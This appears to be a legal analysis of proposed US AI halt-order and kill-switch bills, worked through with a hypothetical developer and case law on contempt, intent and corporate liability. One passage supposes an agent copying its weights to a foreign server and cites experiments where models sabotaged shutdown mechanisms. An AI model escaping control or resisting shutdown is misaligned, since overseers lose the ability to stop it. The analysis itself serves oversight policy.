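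The rule on modified weights should be fairly easy to apply. The rule on training on outputs is harder because the bill doesn't define "substantial". Suppose the halted model wrote 400 billion of the 40 trillion tokens used to train the new model, or 1 percent. If that 1 percent contains every worked example of how to break into a computer, it may account for most of the new model's hacking ability. A judge who measured the share of the text would probably clear Tarn, but one who looked at the effect might not. Under *Taggart*, that disagreement is a reason not to punish Tarn. The Secretary could settle the matter by stating a percentage in the order, or by forbidding any training on the old model's answers about hacking.

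The rule may also cover too much. Read literally, it applies to a tiny model that sorts customer emails, if Tarn trained it on the halted model's answers. The Secretary could exempt such models, but a hurried official may not think of them. But a competitor that collected the halted model's old answers from the internet could train on them freely, unless it knew of the order and was acting in concert with Tarn.

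### When a developer can't comply

In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that a person accused of contempt can defend himself by producing evidence that he is presently unable to comply with the court's order. Richard Rylander was president of two companies, and he disobeyed an order to produce their records for the Internal Revenue Service. He later swore that he didn't have the records but refused to answer questions about it, relying on the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. The Court held that his silence wasn't evidence that he was unable to comply. It also held that he couldn't argue for the first time at the contempt stage that he had lacked the records when the order was issued.

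Other federal authorities take the same approach. In *United States v. Chabot*, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, required the government to show that there was a valid order, that the accused knew of it and that he disobeyed it. The accused then had to show that he couldn't comply. The Department of Justice's archived manual for prosecutors, *Defenses—Inability Versus Refusal to Comply*, treats good-faith inability to comply as a complete defence, even to criminal contempt.

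Courts also expect the accused to have made all reasonable efforts to comply. Tarn would therefore need a list of its running copies, records of the commands it sent to stop them, and an explanation of why each remaining copy was beyond its control. The FRONTIER Act does not expressly make inability to comply a defence to its civil penalties, though judges might be reluctant to fine a company for not doing something it could not do. The criminal offence, by contrast, requires a wilful violation.

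A developer also can't plead inability if it could have complied in a cruder way. When Anthropic received the June export-control order, it couldn't sort its users by nationality, but it could switch the models off for everyone. If it had left them on while it built a nationality check, a plea of inability would have been weak.

Inability is normally no excuse if the accused caused it on purpose. In 1980 a court ordered Paul Lay, a coal-mine operator, to complete remedial work within 30 days. Over the next four years he disobeyed three orders, saying he couldn't afford the work. The trial court found that he had consciously made himself unable to pay by transferring property and money to relatives. In *United States v. Lay* (1985), the Sixth Circuit cited the rule that self-induced inability is no defence to contempt.

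Tarn would clearly fall under that rule if it received a halt order and then spread copies of its model across foreign servers. It is less clear what a court should do if Tarn had never kept a record of where its copies were running. That is careless, but it isn't what Lay did. Under contempt law, such a company would have a plausible excuse for not complying, while a better prepared developer would not.

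### Weights that are already public

If Tarn had published its weights a month before the order, thousands of people might have downloaded them, and Tarn couldn't get those copies back. It would still have to take down its own download page, because leaving the file there would continue the deployment. It should also ask other websites to remove their copies. The order would bind people who had already downloaded the weights only if they had heard about it and were acting in concert with Tarn.

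Releasing the weights was lawful at the time, and Tarn wasn't trying to escape an order it knew was coming, although it did, in one sense, cause its own inability to comply. Treating every such release as defiance would punish a company for failing to foresee an emergency.

The FRONTIER Act is weak in the days just before a halt order, because Tarn could publish the weights during the notice period. That wouldn't defy an order, because none would exist yet, and a later order would come too late to matter. A court might well see a resemblance to Lay, but no penalty would retrieve the copies. Congress should forbid developers to release weights after receiving notice. The Secretary can skip the notice, but that helps only if the Secretary suspects what the developer is about to do.

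### Agents on other people's machines

An AI agent that runs on a customer's computer often depends on the developer's servers. The program on the computer sends a request to the model at each step of the task and can't continue without a response, so Tarn can stop the agent by refusing those requests. If agents that depend on Tarn's servers keep working after the deadline, it is because Tarn has left its service on. If Tarn has licensed the weights to customers who run them on their own hardware, it should use whatever remote controls and contractual rights it has to stop them.

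A halt order is harder to apply to a copy that escapes. Suppose an agent copies Tarn's weights to a rented server abroad. Tarn isn't making that copy available to anyone or using it internally, so an order under the FRONTIER Act arguably wouldn't cover it. The AI Kill Switch Act is worded more broadly, and the Secretary could order Tarn to shut down the technology itself. If Tarn had cancelled the agent's passwords and alerted the server's owner but still failed to shut down the copy, it would have a real defence of inability. Responsibility for what the agent does in the meantime is a separate question. Palisade Research and others have found in experiments that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, so developers need a way to stop a model without its cooperation.

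### A hospital that depends on the model

Suppose a hospital uses Tarn's model to warn doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs, and its staff no longer check by hand. Patients may die if Tarn switches the model off at midnight, but keeping it on for the hospital would disobey the order. The danger of obeying is not an excuse for disobeying under either bill.

Tarn might plead necessity, the defence that breaking the law prevented a greater harm, but the closest precedent is discouraging. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), a Californian group kept distributing marijuana after a court ordered it to stop, arguing that seriously ill patients needed the drug. The Supreme Court rejected a medical necessity exception because Congress had already judged that marijuana had no medical benefits that justified one. Tarn could answer that Congress has made no such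 judgment about hospital software. But both bills let officials tailor an order, so a judge would ask why Tarn hadn't requested an exception.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary exempt the hospital, but the 14 days allowed for answering a request are far too long. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials writing its rules to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup system. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) similarly warns businesses that they could lose an important system overnight unless they have a second one ready.

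If the order made no exception, Tarn's least bad option would be to cut off everyone else, keep the hospital connected for the few hours it needed to switch to a backup, and tell the Secretary immediately. That would still be a breach, but the AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider good-faith efforts and voluntary disclosure when setting the penalty.

### The duty to keep a working off switch

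Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, says that AI companies currently have no legal obligation to maintain a way to shut down their systems, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created one by requiring developers, before they started training a covered model, to be able to carry out a full shutdown.

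Lieu's bill would require companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. The first rules would be due 90 days after enactment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would operate the switch itself and the government would get no direct access to its servers.

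This duty lets the government prove a breach earlier and more easily. Investigators could subpoena Tarn's engineers before any incident or order and ask how they would stop every copy. If they had no way to do so, Tarn would owe up to $2 million a day, compared with up to $20 million a day for violating an order. Without the duty, the government would have to wait for an emergency, issue an order, show that the developer disobeyed, and then argue about whether the developer could have obeyed. The duty also makes inability a much less attractive excuse, because a developer that claims it never had the means to stop its model admits that it breached this duty.

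Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, doubts that the government could use such a law fast enough to stop a cyber intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies would meet the required minimum and stop competing on safety. He is right that an off switch won't recall a copy that has already escaped. His second concern is less persuasive here, because any sensible standard would require a company to be able to turn off its own servers, and the bill doesn't prevent companies from doing more than it requires.

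The duty is hard to apply to published weights, since no company can shut down copies on other people's computers. Read literally, it might prevent large companies from publishing the weights of covered models. When updating the bill's definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how companies make weights available, and could exempt models with published weights. Senate Bill 1047 handled this more simply by limiting a full shutdown to the models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

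The bill's exception for technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days is a more serious flaw. The exception is reasonable when an engineer finds a broken switch during a drill, but it applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. If Tarn's switch failed on the day of an order and the model ran for three more weeks while Tarn repaired it, Tarn could argue that it had committed no violation. Congress should limit the exception to defects that a company finds and fixes before it receives an order, and should require regular shutdown drills to uncover such defects.

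## What the accused must have known or intended

Tarn Labs may have left its model running because an executive decided to ignore the halt order, or because everyone forgot that the engineers had a copy of the model. Tarn breached the order either way, but whether anyone could go to prison depends on the mental element, meaning what the accused must have known, intended or disregarded to be liable.

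Mental elements can be ranked in five levels, and a false figure for training compute can illustrate all of them. Suppose Tarn trains a second model, using 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for a later run of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. The total, 1.2 × 10^26, is above the American threshold of 10^26. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security asks Tarn for the total. Tarn answers 9 × 10^25 and releases the model without the public report that the FRONTIER Act would require.

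| Mental element | Why Tarn left out the later run | AI rules at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability: no fault needed | A software fault erased the record, and careful checks missed it | Most civil penalties in the FRONTIER Act |
| Negligence: should have known of the risk | An employee never asked whether anyone had trained the model further | EU AI Act, Article 101; in effect, California's ban on false statements |
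| Recklessness: knew of a substantial and unjustified risk | She suspected that there had been another run but didn't check | None by name |
| Knowledge: knew the facts | She knew that the figure was too low, but not that sending it was unlawful | FRONTIER Act, section 4(e), on model reports |
| Wilfulness: usually, also knew that the conduct was unlawful | A lawyer had told her that a false answer was a crime | FRONTIER Act, section 8(m)(3), on halt orders |

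The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. Congress, would set a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day for a missing model report, and the clause doesn't mention the developer's state of mind. Judges usually read a mental element into a criminal statute that lacks one, but they seldom do so for civil penalties, so Tarn would owe a penalty in all five cases.

The letter to the Under Secretary falls under section 1001, the general federal law on false statements, which applies only to people who act knowingly and wilfully. The Justice Department accepted in 2014 that such people must know the statement is unlawful, so only the employee in the last row has committed that crime.

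If Tarn had sent the same figure to the European Commission, it would risk a fine in every case except the software fault, because Article 101 covers information supplied "intentionally or negligently". Tarn's figure is only 25 percent too low, which is within the Commission's 30 percent margin, but that margin is for uncertain estimates and shouldn't excuse a company that left out a whole run it could have found by asking its own staff.

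Ignorance of the law is unlikely to help a company in Europe. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data-protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can be fined only if it was at fault. But it also held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it realised this.

### What "wilfully" means

Sillasse Bryan sold pistols on Brooklyn street corners known for drug dealing. He had other people buy the guns for him in Ohio and assured them he would file off the serial numbers. A jury convicted him of wilfully dealing in firearms without a federal licence, although the prosecution had no evidence that he had ever heard of the licensing law.

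Justice Stevens (1998), writing for the Supreme Court in *Bryan v. United States*, explained that to act wilfully, a person normally has to know that his conduct is unlawful, but not which law it breaks. Acting knowingly requires less. A man who knows that his gun fires like a machine gun knowingly possesses a machine gun, even if he thinks it is legal to have one.

A halt order makes wilfulness fairly easy to prove, because it states what the developer must stop doing. Prosecutors would have to show that Tarn's chief executive knew the order forbade keeping the engineers' copy, or at least knew that keeping it was unlawful, but not that he had read section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. If he sincerely but unreasonably believed that the order covered only customers, Tarn might still owe civil penalties, but he would have a good defence to the criminal charge, which carries up to ten years in prison.

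Courts sometimes require proof that the accused knew the law when it is so technical that people might break it innocently. In criminal tax cases, prosecutors may have to prove that the accused knew of the specific tax rule. The U.S. Supreme Court (1994) required similar proof in *Ratzlaf v. United States*. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000 and went from bank to bank buying cheques for just under $10,000 each to avoid the reports that banks had to make on larger cash transactions. The Court held that he wasn't guilty of wilfully breaking the law against splitting up transactions unless he knew that splitting them was unlawful. Congress removed the word "wilfully" from that offence later the same year.

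A developer that divides a training project among several companies to stay under 10^26 operations does much the same thing as Ratzlaf did. If Congress ever makes that a crime, it should decide in advance whether to imprison an executive who meant to avoid the threshold but thought his method was lawful.

### The Upper Big Branch mine

Donald Blankenship ran Massey Energy, which owned the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. An explosion there on 5 April 2010 killed 29 miners. Inspectors had found 549 safety violations at the mine in 2009, many for poor ventilation or build-ups of combustible material. Judge Wynn (2017), in *US v. Donald Blankenship*, recounts the trial evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, as appeals judges do after a conviction.

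Blankenship received daily reports of the violations. A senior safety official warned him that the violations were dangerous and that managers at many Massey mines thought they could pay the fines as long as they produced enough coal. Blankenship told the employee in charge of Upper Big Branch that breaking the safety laws and paying the fines was cheaper than obeying them. He also had a section of the mine reopened without a legally required airway. Employees told him that understaffing was a key cause of the violations, but Massey cut staff at the mine less than two months before the explosion.

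Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to wilfully violate mine-safety rules and to defraud the inspectors. They also charged him with securities fraud and with making false statements to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those statements, issued after the explosion, assured investors that Massey didn't condone safety violations and strove to comply with all regulations at all times.

After a six-week trial, a jury convicted Don Blankenship on 3 December 2015 of conspiring to violate the safety rules, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Appeals Court Upholds Don Blankenships Conviction* (2017). It acquitted him of all the other charges. Maryland Appellate Blog's *Fourth Circuit delves into the conundrum of willfulness* (2017) notes that those charges were felonies, while the conviction was for a misdemeanour. The judge gave him the maximum sentence of a year in prison and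 a $250,000 fine.

The jurors didn't explain the acquittals, but the statements to investors were mostly about Massey's attitude, and it is hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a company didn't "strive" to do something. Prosecutors would have the same trouble with an AI developer's claim that it takes catastrophic risk seriously. They would have a much stronger case if the developer had reported a false number of operations or testing days.

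On appeal, Blankenship objected to the trial judge's instructions on wilfulness, which let the jury convict him if he had acted with reckless disregard for whether his decisions would cause a violation. He argued that, under *Bryan*, the jury could convict him only if he knew he was breaking the law.

Wynn and two other judges of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously disagreed. *Bryan* describes what "wilful" means "as a general matter" and lists careless disregard among the word's possible meanings. Wynn also relied on the history of mining law. In 1974 another appeals court had read "wilfully" in an earlier mining statute to include reckless disregard. Congress used the word again when it replaced that statute, and complained that mine operators still found it cheaper to pay penalties than to make their mines safe.

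Coal industry associations argued that violations are inevitable in mining and that the ruling would discourage executives from supervising safety closely. Wynn answered that a jury can infer wilfulness when violations continue despite repeated warnings, and that an executive who deliberately ignores the safety rules can also be reckless. Blankenship argued that he could have been convicted even if he wanted fewer violations. Wynn compared him to a driver who knows his brakes don't work and is liable even if he hopes not to hit anyone.

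These answers are mostly convincing, but the opinion is weak where it approves an instruction that treats ignoring a rule the defendant "should have known" as reckless disregard. That sounds more like negligence, which is a poor reason to send someone to prison.

*Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Wall, Wood and colleagues) urged the Supreme Court not to hear Blankenship's case, and in October 2017 the Court declined to hear it. In *United States v. Blankenship* (2021), the Fourth Circuit left his conviction in place, although prosecutors had failed to hand over documents before the trial.

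The FRONTIER Act has no predecessor, so a court could easily read "wilfully" more narrowly there than Wynn did in the mining law. But prosecutors could also rely on *United States v. Rapone* (1997), which Wynn cites. In that case, the federal appeals court in Washington defined wilfulness, for criminal contempt, as deliberate or reckless disregard of a court order. Because a halt order closely resembles an injunction, prosecutors could argue that the same definition applies.

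If courts follow *Rapone*, Tarn's chief executive could be guilty even without knowing for certain that the engineers' copy was still running, for example if two employees told him that it probably was and he went on holiday without asking anyone to check. That seems fair, because he had been warned in the order that the model might be catastrophically dangerous. A recklessness standard would be harsher on someone who had misunderstood how to count training operations and had never received a warning.

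### Choosing not to know

Someone who suspects the truth may deliberately avoid learning it. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong appliance maker, bought a French company's deep fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it was a copy. He didn't find the French company's patent.

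The French company sued, and Pentalpha said that it hadn't known about the patent. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless treated Pentalpha as having known, under the doctrine of wilful blindness. The doctrine requires that the accused believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A mere risk isn't enough, and neither is a failure to investigate. The suit was civil, but the Court took the test from criminal law.

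Suppose Tarn's engineers tell the head of training that the reinforcement-learning run will probably take the model over the threshold, and he orders them to switch off the program that counts operations. He meets both conditions for wilful blindness, so a court could treat him as knowing that the reported figure was too low. If Tarn had simply never installed such a program, it would be careless but not wilfully blind.

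A decision not to test for a danger is harder to treat as knowledge. Tarn's managers might think there is a 10 percent chance that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. That risk is alarming, but the probability isn't high, so skipping the test wouldn't be wilful blindness. It might well be reckless, but recklessness, the mental element that best fits a small chance of a huge disaster, does not appear in any of the AI rules in the table.

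What Tarn writes afterwards may matter more than its decision not to test. If its report implies that it assessed the danger and found none, Tarn knows that it made no such assessment, so the government doesn't need the doctrine. If Tarn admits in the report that it ran no test, it hasn't lied, though it might have broken a promise in its own safety framework.

Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented in *Global-Tech*, arguing that wilful blindness isn't knowledge and that judges shouldn't extend a statute by analogy. He also doubted that people who avoid the truth are always as blameworthy as people who know it, since they may have good reasons. A developer may have a good reason not to test whether its model can design a pathogen, because a successful test would produce the design, though it is hard to think of a good reason for switching off a counter.

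### Sincere mistakes about unclear rules

A developer can know every fact and still misread the law. The FRONTIER Act counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts at a task and the training program then adjusts the weights. Suppose 2.5 × 10^25 of the 3 × 10^25 operations in Tarn's later run went into generating attempts. The model's total is 1.2 × 10^26 if those operations count and 9.5 × 10^25, just under the threshold, if they don't. The higher figure is probably right, since the attempts exist only to train the model, but an engineer could honestly disagree.

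In *Safeco Insurance Co. v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that Safeco had misread an unclear law but hadn't wilfully violated it. The law, a federal civil statute, required insurers to tell customers when a credit report led to a worse price. Safeco believed that this didn't apply to a customer's first policy. Wilfulness under the statute included recklessness, but the Court found Safeco's reading too reasonable to be reckless.

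Lower courts took *Safeco* to mean that a company was not liable if its lawyers could later find a reasonable reading of the law that fitted what it had done, even if nobody there had believed that reading at the time. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach for the False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly send the government false claims for payment. Pharmacies had reported their full retail prices as their "usual and customary" prices, although they sold many drugs at a discount. There was evidence that they thought they should report the discounted prices and had tried to hide them. The Court unanimously held that whether the pharmacies acted knowingly depended on what they believed when they made the claims.

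The same approach would suit AI reporting. If Tarn's engineers sincerely thought that generating attempts didn't count, Tarn made a mistake. But Tarn lied if one of them wrote that the attempts obviously counted but nobody would check, even if its lawyers later find a reasonable argument for leaving them out. *SuperValu* wouldn't fully apply, because the False Claims Act defines "knowingly" to include recklessness, while the FRONTIER Act doesn't define the word. A court might therefore acquit a developer that had serious doubts about its reading and filed the lower figure anyway.

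Officials can remove much of this defence by publishing a worked example of how to count reinforcement learning. A developer that had read the example could hardly claim to have misunderstood the rule.

### The case for and against strict liability

Strict liability is attractive mainly because it is easy to prove. The government would need only the halt order and records showing that the engineers' copy kept running, not emails showing what the chief executive thought. Large companies also divide their work, so the person who signs a report may not know what the training team did. Under strict liability, the company has to make sure the right person finds out.

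Strict liability also denies badly run companies an unfair advantage. If developers were liable only for statements they knew were false, one with chaotic records would be safer than one that measured carefully, because the careful developer could later be shown to have had the right figure. Judges can still be lenient, because most of the FRONTIER Act's penalties are maximums.

The objection is that a company can do everything properly and still be wrong. Suppose Tarn estimates its compute from its hardware, assumes the chips reached 40 percent of their top speed, and gets a total of 9.5 × 10^25. If they reached 44 percent, the total was about 1.05 × 10^26, and Tarn has missed every duty that starts at 10^26.

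Tests for dangerous abilities are far less certain than counts of operations. A developer may report after months of work that its safeguards resist attack, and somebody may get past them a week later. Penalizing every such error would make reports too cautious to be useful, just as penalizing every failed forecast would. Strict liability also weakens the stigma of a penalty, because the public can't tell whether a penalized company lied or had a faulty logging program.

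Congress has moved away from strict liability before. Its 1968 gun law arguably made every unlicensed dealer a criminal, even one who believed he was acting lawfully. In 1986 Congress added "knowingly" to some of the law's offences and "wilfully" to most others. The case for such leniency is weaker when the penalty is only financial.

Strict liability works best for facts that a company can look up, but even these can be hard to establish. The FRONTIER Act would require a large private developer to register everyone who has beneficially owned at least 5 percent of it during the past five years. If an investment fund conceals who is behind it, the developer may unknowingly file a false list. The daily penalty for false registration is a fixed sum, so a judge couldn't reduce it. A short period for corrections would protect developers that made honest mistakes without excusing those that lied.

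The bill sets a stricter standard for developers than for auditors. An auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, breaks the rule on truthful reports only if it knowingly makes a material misrepresentation or omission. A very large developer that makes one in its own report after the audit owes a penalty even if it did not know. This strict liability is defensible while the developer only has to summarise the auditor's findings correctly. But the Under Secretary could also require forecasts in that report, and developers would then be penalised for honest forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

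### The good-faith exception

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) bans false or misleading statements without using the word "knowingly", but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception protects a careful developer, while one who makes a false statement sincerely but carelessly still breaks the law.

This is close to a negligence rule, except that the developer probably has to prove its own innocence. Courts usually require the party relying on an exception to show that it applies, as the Supreme Court did in *FTC v. Morton Salt* (1948). That makes sense here because Tarn has the records and the government doesn't.

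Section 4(e) of the FRONTIER Act has the same exception, but it also requires the developer to have acted "knowingly". A developer that knows its statement is inaccurate can hardly be making it in good faith, so the exception seems to add little. Government lawyers could argue that "knowingly" must therefore mean only that the developer meant to publish the statement. But courts usually apply the word to whatever makes the conduct wrongful, which here is the inaccuracy. Section 4(e) therefore probably wouldn't cover a careless error that California's rule forbids. Congress could restore the compromise by deleting "knowingly".

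The main drawback of the exception is that a court has to decide what was reasonable when AI developers have few settled methods for it to use as a comparison. Each side would hire experts to argue about how many days of testing were enough. Companies would also write memos in advance to justify their choices, and a well-written memo may help a careless company more than better testing would.

Courts don't have to accept two days of testing as reasonable just because most developers test for two days. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

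Officials could make these disputes rarer by publishing approved methods and accepting that a developer who followed them had acted reasonably. That would work well for counting operations but would be riskier for danger tests, since a method that was adequate for last year's models may miss what this year's models can do.

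## Whose act it is: the company, its officers, its suppliers or the AI system

A company can read orders and write reports only through people, so a court must decide whose knowledge counts as Tarn Labs' before it can decide what Tarn knew or intended. Suppose Tarn's chief executive received the halt order and told everyone to switch the model off, but the leader of one engineering team, who was behind schedule, left a copy running. He disobeyed both the Secretary of Commerce and his employer. The rules that determine whether Tarn is legally responsible for what he did are called rules of attribution.

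### Employees and the company

Under American federal law, Tarn probably does. In the leading case, the New York Central railroad charged the published price for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit in 1904, usually 23 cents per hundred pounds, and then refunded 5 cents, which federal law forbade. Its traffic managers had arranged the refunds by letter so that the customer wouldn't ship by water instead. The trial court fined the assistant manager $6,000 and the company $108,000.

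In the U.S. Supreme Court case *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the railroad argued that a company couldn't commit the crime of giving banned refunds. It said that neither its board nor its shareholders had authorised the crime, and that the fine would fall on shareholders who had done nothing wrong. Justice Day answered that the managers had authority to set rates, so the law could treat their knowledge and purposes as the company's. He added that the ban had been impossible to enforce while only individuals faced punishment, because the companies got the benefit.

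Federal courts now generally ask whether the employee acted within the scope of his job and at least partly to benefit the company. Telling him not to do it is no defence. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a manager had twice told a hotel's purchasing agent to stay out of an illegal boycott of suppliers. The agent threatened a supplier anyway, out of personal dislike for its representative, and an appeals court upheld the company's conviction. Tarn's team leader kept the copy running to finish Tarn's product, so his breach is Tarn's too. The breach probably wouldn't be Tarn's if he had kept the copy running to sell hacking services for his own profit.

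Hasnas (2010), in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, calls the 1909 decision a serious mistake because convicting one party for another's crime conflicts with the ethical basis of criminal law. The objection is fair when a company gave the right instructions and checked that people followed them. It is weaker against a civil penalty, which carries less blame and mostly takes money from people who would have profited from the breach.

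English criminal law is narrower. According to HSF Kramer, prosecutors used to need an offender who represented the company's "directing mind and will". In a large company that usually meant somebody too senior to have handled the details. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed the test for economic crimes, and section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the change to all offences from 29 June 2026. A company now commits an offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole or a substantial part of the business.

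According to Mondaq, prosecutors don't have to show that the company authorised the act or knew about it. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) points out that a good compliance programme is no defence, and that a manager's real influence matters more than his title. Tarn's head of training would almost certainly qualify. The leader of one engineering team among twenty probably wouldn't, so in England Tarn wouldn't be liable for his crime unless another rule applied.

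Britain has no halt-order law for AI, but the 2026 Act also lets ministers extend parts of the Online Safety Act to AI services that generate illegal content. Those parts include the power of Ofcom, the communications regulator, to demand information. If ministers extend that power, the seniority of the person who sends Ofcom a false answer may matter a good deal.

The EU's approach to fines is closer to the American one. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, a data-protection case, the Court of Justice held that a company is liable for infringements by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if its managers did not know about them. The European Commission would presumably apply the same principle to a developer that sends it misleading information.

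### Knowledge divided among employees

It is harder to attribute a false statement to a company when no single employee knows enough to be guilty. Suppose Tarn's safety team knows that outside experts had two days to test the model, and another team knows that engineers retrained it afterwards. The employee who writes the public report knows neither fact and writes that experts thoroughly tested the released version. Did Tarn make the inaccurate statement knowingly, as a breach of section 4(e) of the FRONTIER Act requires?

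*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) suggests that a company knows what its employees collectively know, even if no one employee knows all of it. A customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by handing a teller several cheques for smaller amounts. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but didn't report these. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved this instruction. It reasoned that large companies divide knowledge into small pieces and shouldn't escape liability by doing so.

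In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a company doesn't have a guilty state of mind merely because its employees innocently knew separate facts that together would show its statements were false. The company advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling slightly radioactive material and had assured it that it had no conflicts of interest, but it had dealings with businesses that stood to gain from such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act. The jury instructions allowed a finding that the company had acted knowingly based on the combined knowledge of its employees, even if none of them knew that the assurances were false. The appeals court set aside the verdict on the False Claims Act claims because of those instructions.

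The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Boston jury pooled the employees' knowledge of the facts and the rule, but it also had to find that the bank acted wilfully, which it could infer from flagrant indifference to its duties. The Washington court was worried about skipping that kind of finding. Tarn's case looks more like the Washington one, because three honest people produced the false sentence, and calling it a knowing falsehood stretches the meaning of "knowing".

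But this answer lets Tarn protect itself by keeping its teams apart. A simple remedy is to make one officer sign each report after checking with every team that contributed to it. If she signs without checking, she has been at least reckless, and nobody has to combine what the separate teams knew. The FRONTIER Act puts its signature requirement in the wrong place. The auditor's lead partner must certify that the assessment report is accurate, but the developer's own officers don't have to certify the report they send to the government afterwards.

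### When officers answer personally

Section 8(m)(3) of the FRONTIER Act, which is before the U.S. Congress, applies to anyone who wilfully "directs, induces, or procures" a breach of a halt order. An executive who tells an engineer to keep the copy running commits the crime even though she doesn't run it herself. She commits it even if the engineer is innocent because she told him the order had lapsed.

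An executive who learns about the copy and says nothing is a harder case, because silence isn't obviously directing or procuring. Prosecutors would cite *Wilson v. United States* (1911), in which the president of a telegraph company refused to hand over its letter books to a grand jury. The Supreme Court held that a command to a company is in effect a command to the people in charge of it. If they know of the command and don't do what is in their power to obey it, they can be punished for contempt along with the company.

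Individuals could also owe the civil penalty for defying a halt order, up to $10 million a day, because the bill imposes it on any "person bound" by the order. That seems to include an engineer who knows about the order and helps to break it. The engineer could argue that the bill doesn't cover employees, because it mentions only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and "any other person" acting in concert with them, while the federal rule on injunctions lists officers and employees separately from outsiders. Congress should specify whether employees are covered, because a penalty of that size would ruin most of them. For false reports, only the developer can owe the section 4 penalties, so an employee who deliberately falsifies a model report owes nothing under the bill itself.

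Food and drug law goes much further than either. Joseph Dotterweich was president of a Buffalo company that bought drugs, repackaged them and shipped them under its own label. Some were adulterated or mislabelled. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree about the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. There was no proof that he knew about the defects, but the Court held him liable because he had "a responsible share" in the transaction.

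*United States v. Park* (1975) applied this responsible-officer doctrine to a much larger business. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He checked that a vice president was dealing with it, but a second inspection still found rodents. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he had been fined $250. The government had to show only that he had the authority and responsibility to prevent or promptly correct the violation and failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to do this would have a defence.

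The doctrine is harder to accept when it sends officers to prison. Jack DeCoster and his son Peter ran an egg company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010 that may have sickened 56,000 people. They pleaded guilty as responsible officers, and the government accepted that they hadn't known the eggs were contaminated. Each was sentenced to three months in prison. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences by two votes to one. Judge Gruender, whose vote was needed for the majority, relied on the trial judge's finding that the two men had been negligent. He thought that imprisoning an officer with no personal fault would raise serious constitutional doubts. The dissenting judge would have required more than negligence for a prison sentence.

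The *Park* doctrine probably wouldn't apply to a halt order, because *Park* concerned a misdemeanour that needs no guilty mind, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires wilfulness and allows ten years in prison. Congress could add a lesser offence for an officer who has the power to stop a model and negligently fails to do so. That would be defensible, since a chief executive can order a model switched off and then check that it was. It would be a bad rule for reports, because the officer would be liable for hundreds of technical judgments that she can't personally redo.

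### Boeing and its pilot

Boeing is probably the best-known recent example of a company that admitted lying to a safety regulator, and no one was convicted. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with changes to MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down.

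Prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States. The company's agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2021) attributes the deception to two of its technical pilots, who misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decided how much training airline pilots needed. Boeing admitted responsibility for the two employees' actions and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, and prosecutors put the charge on hold.

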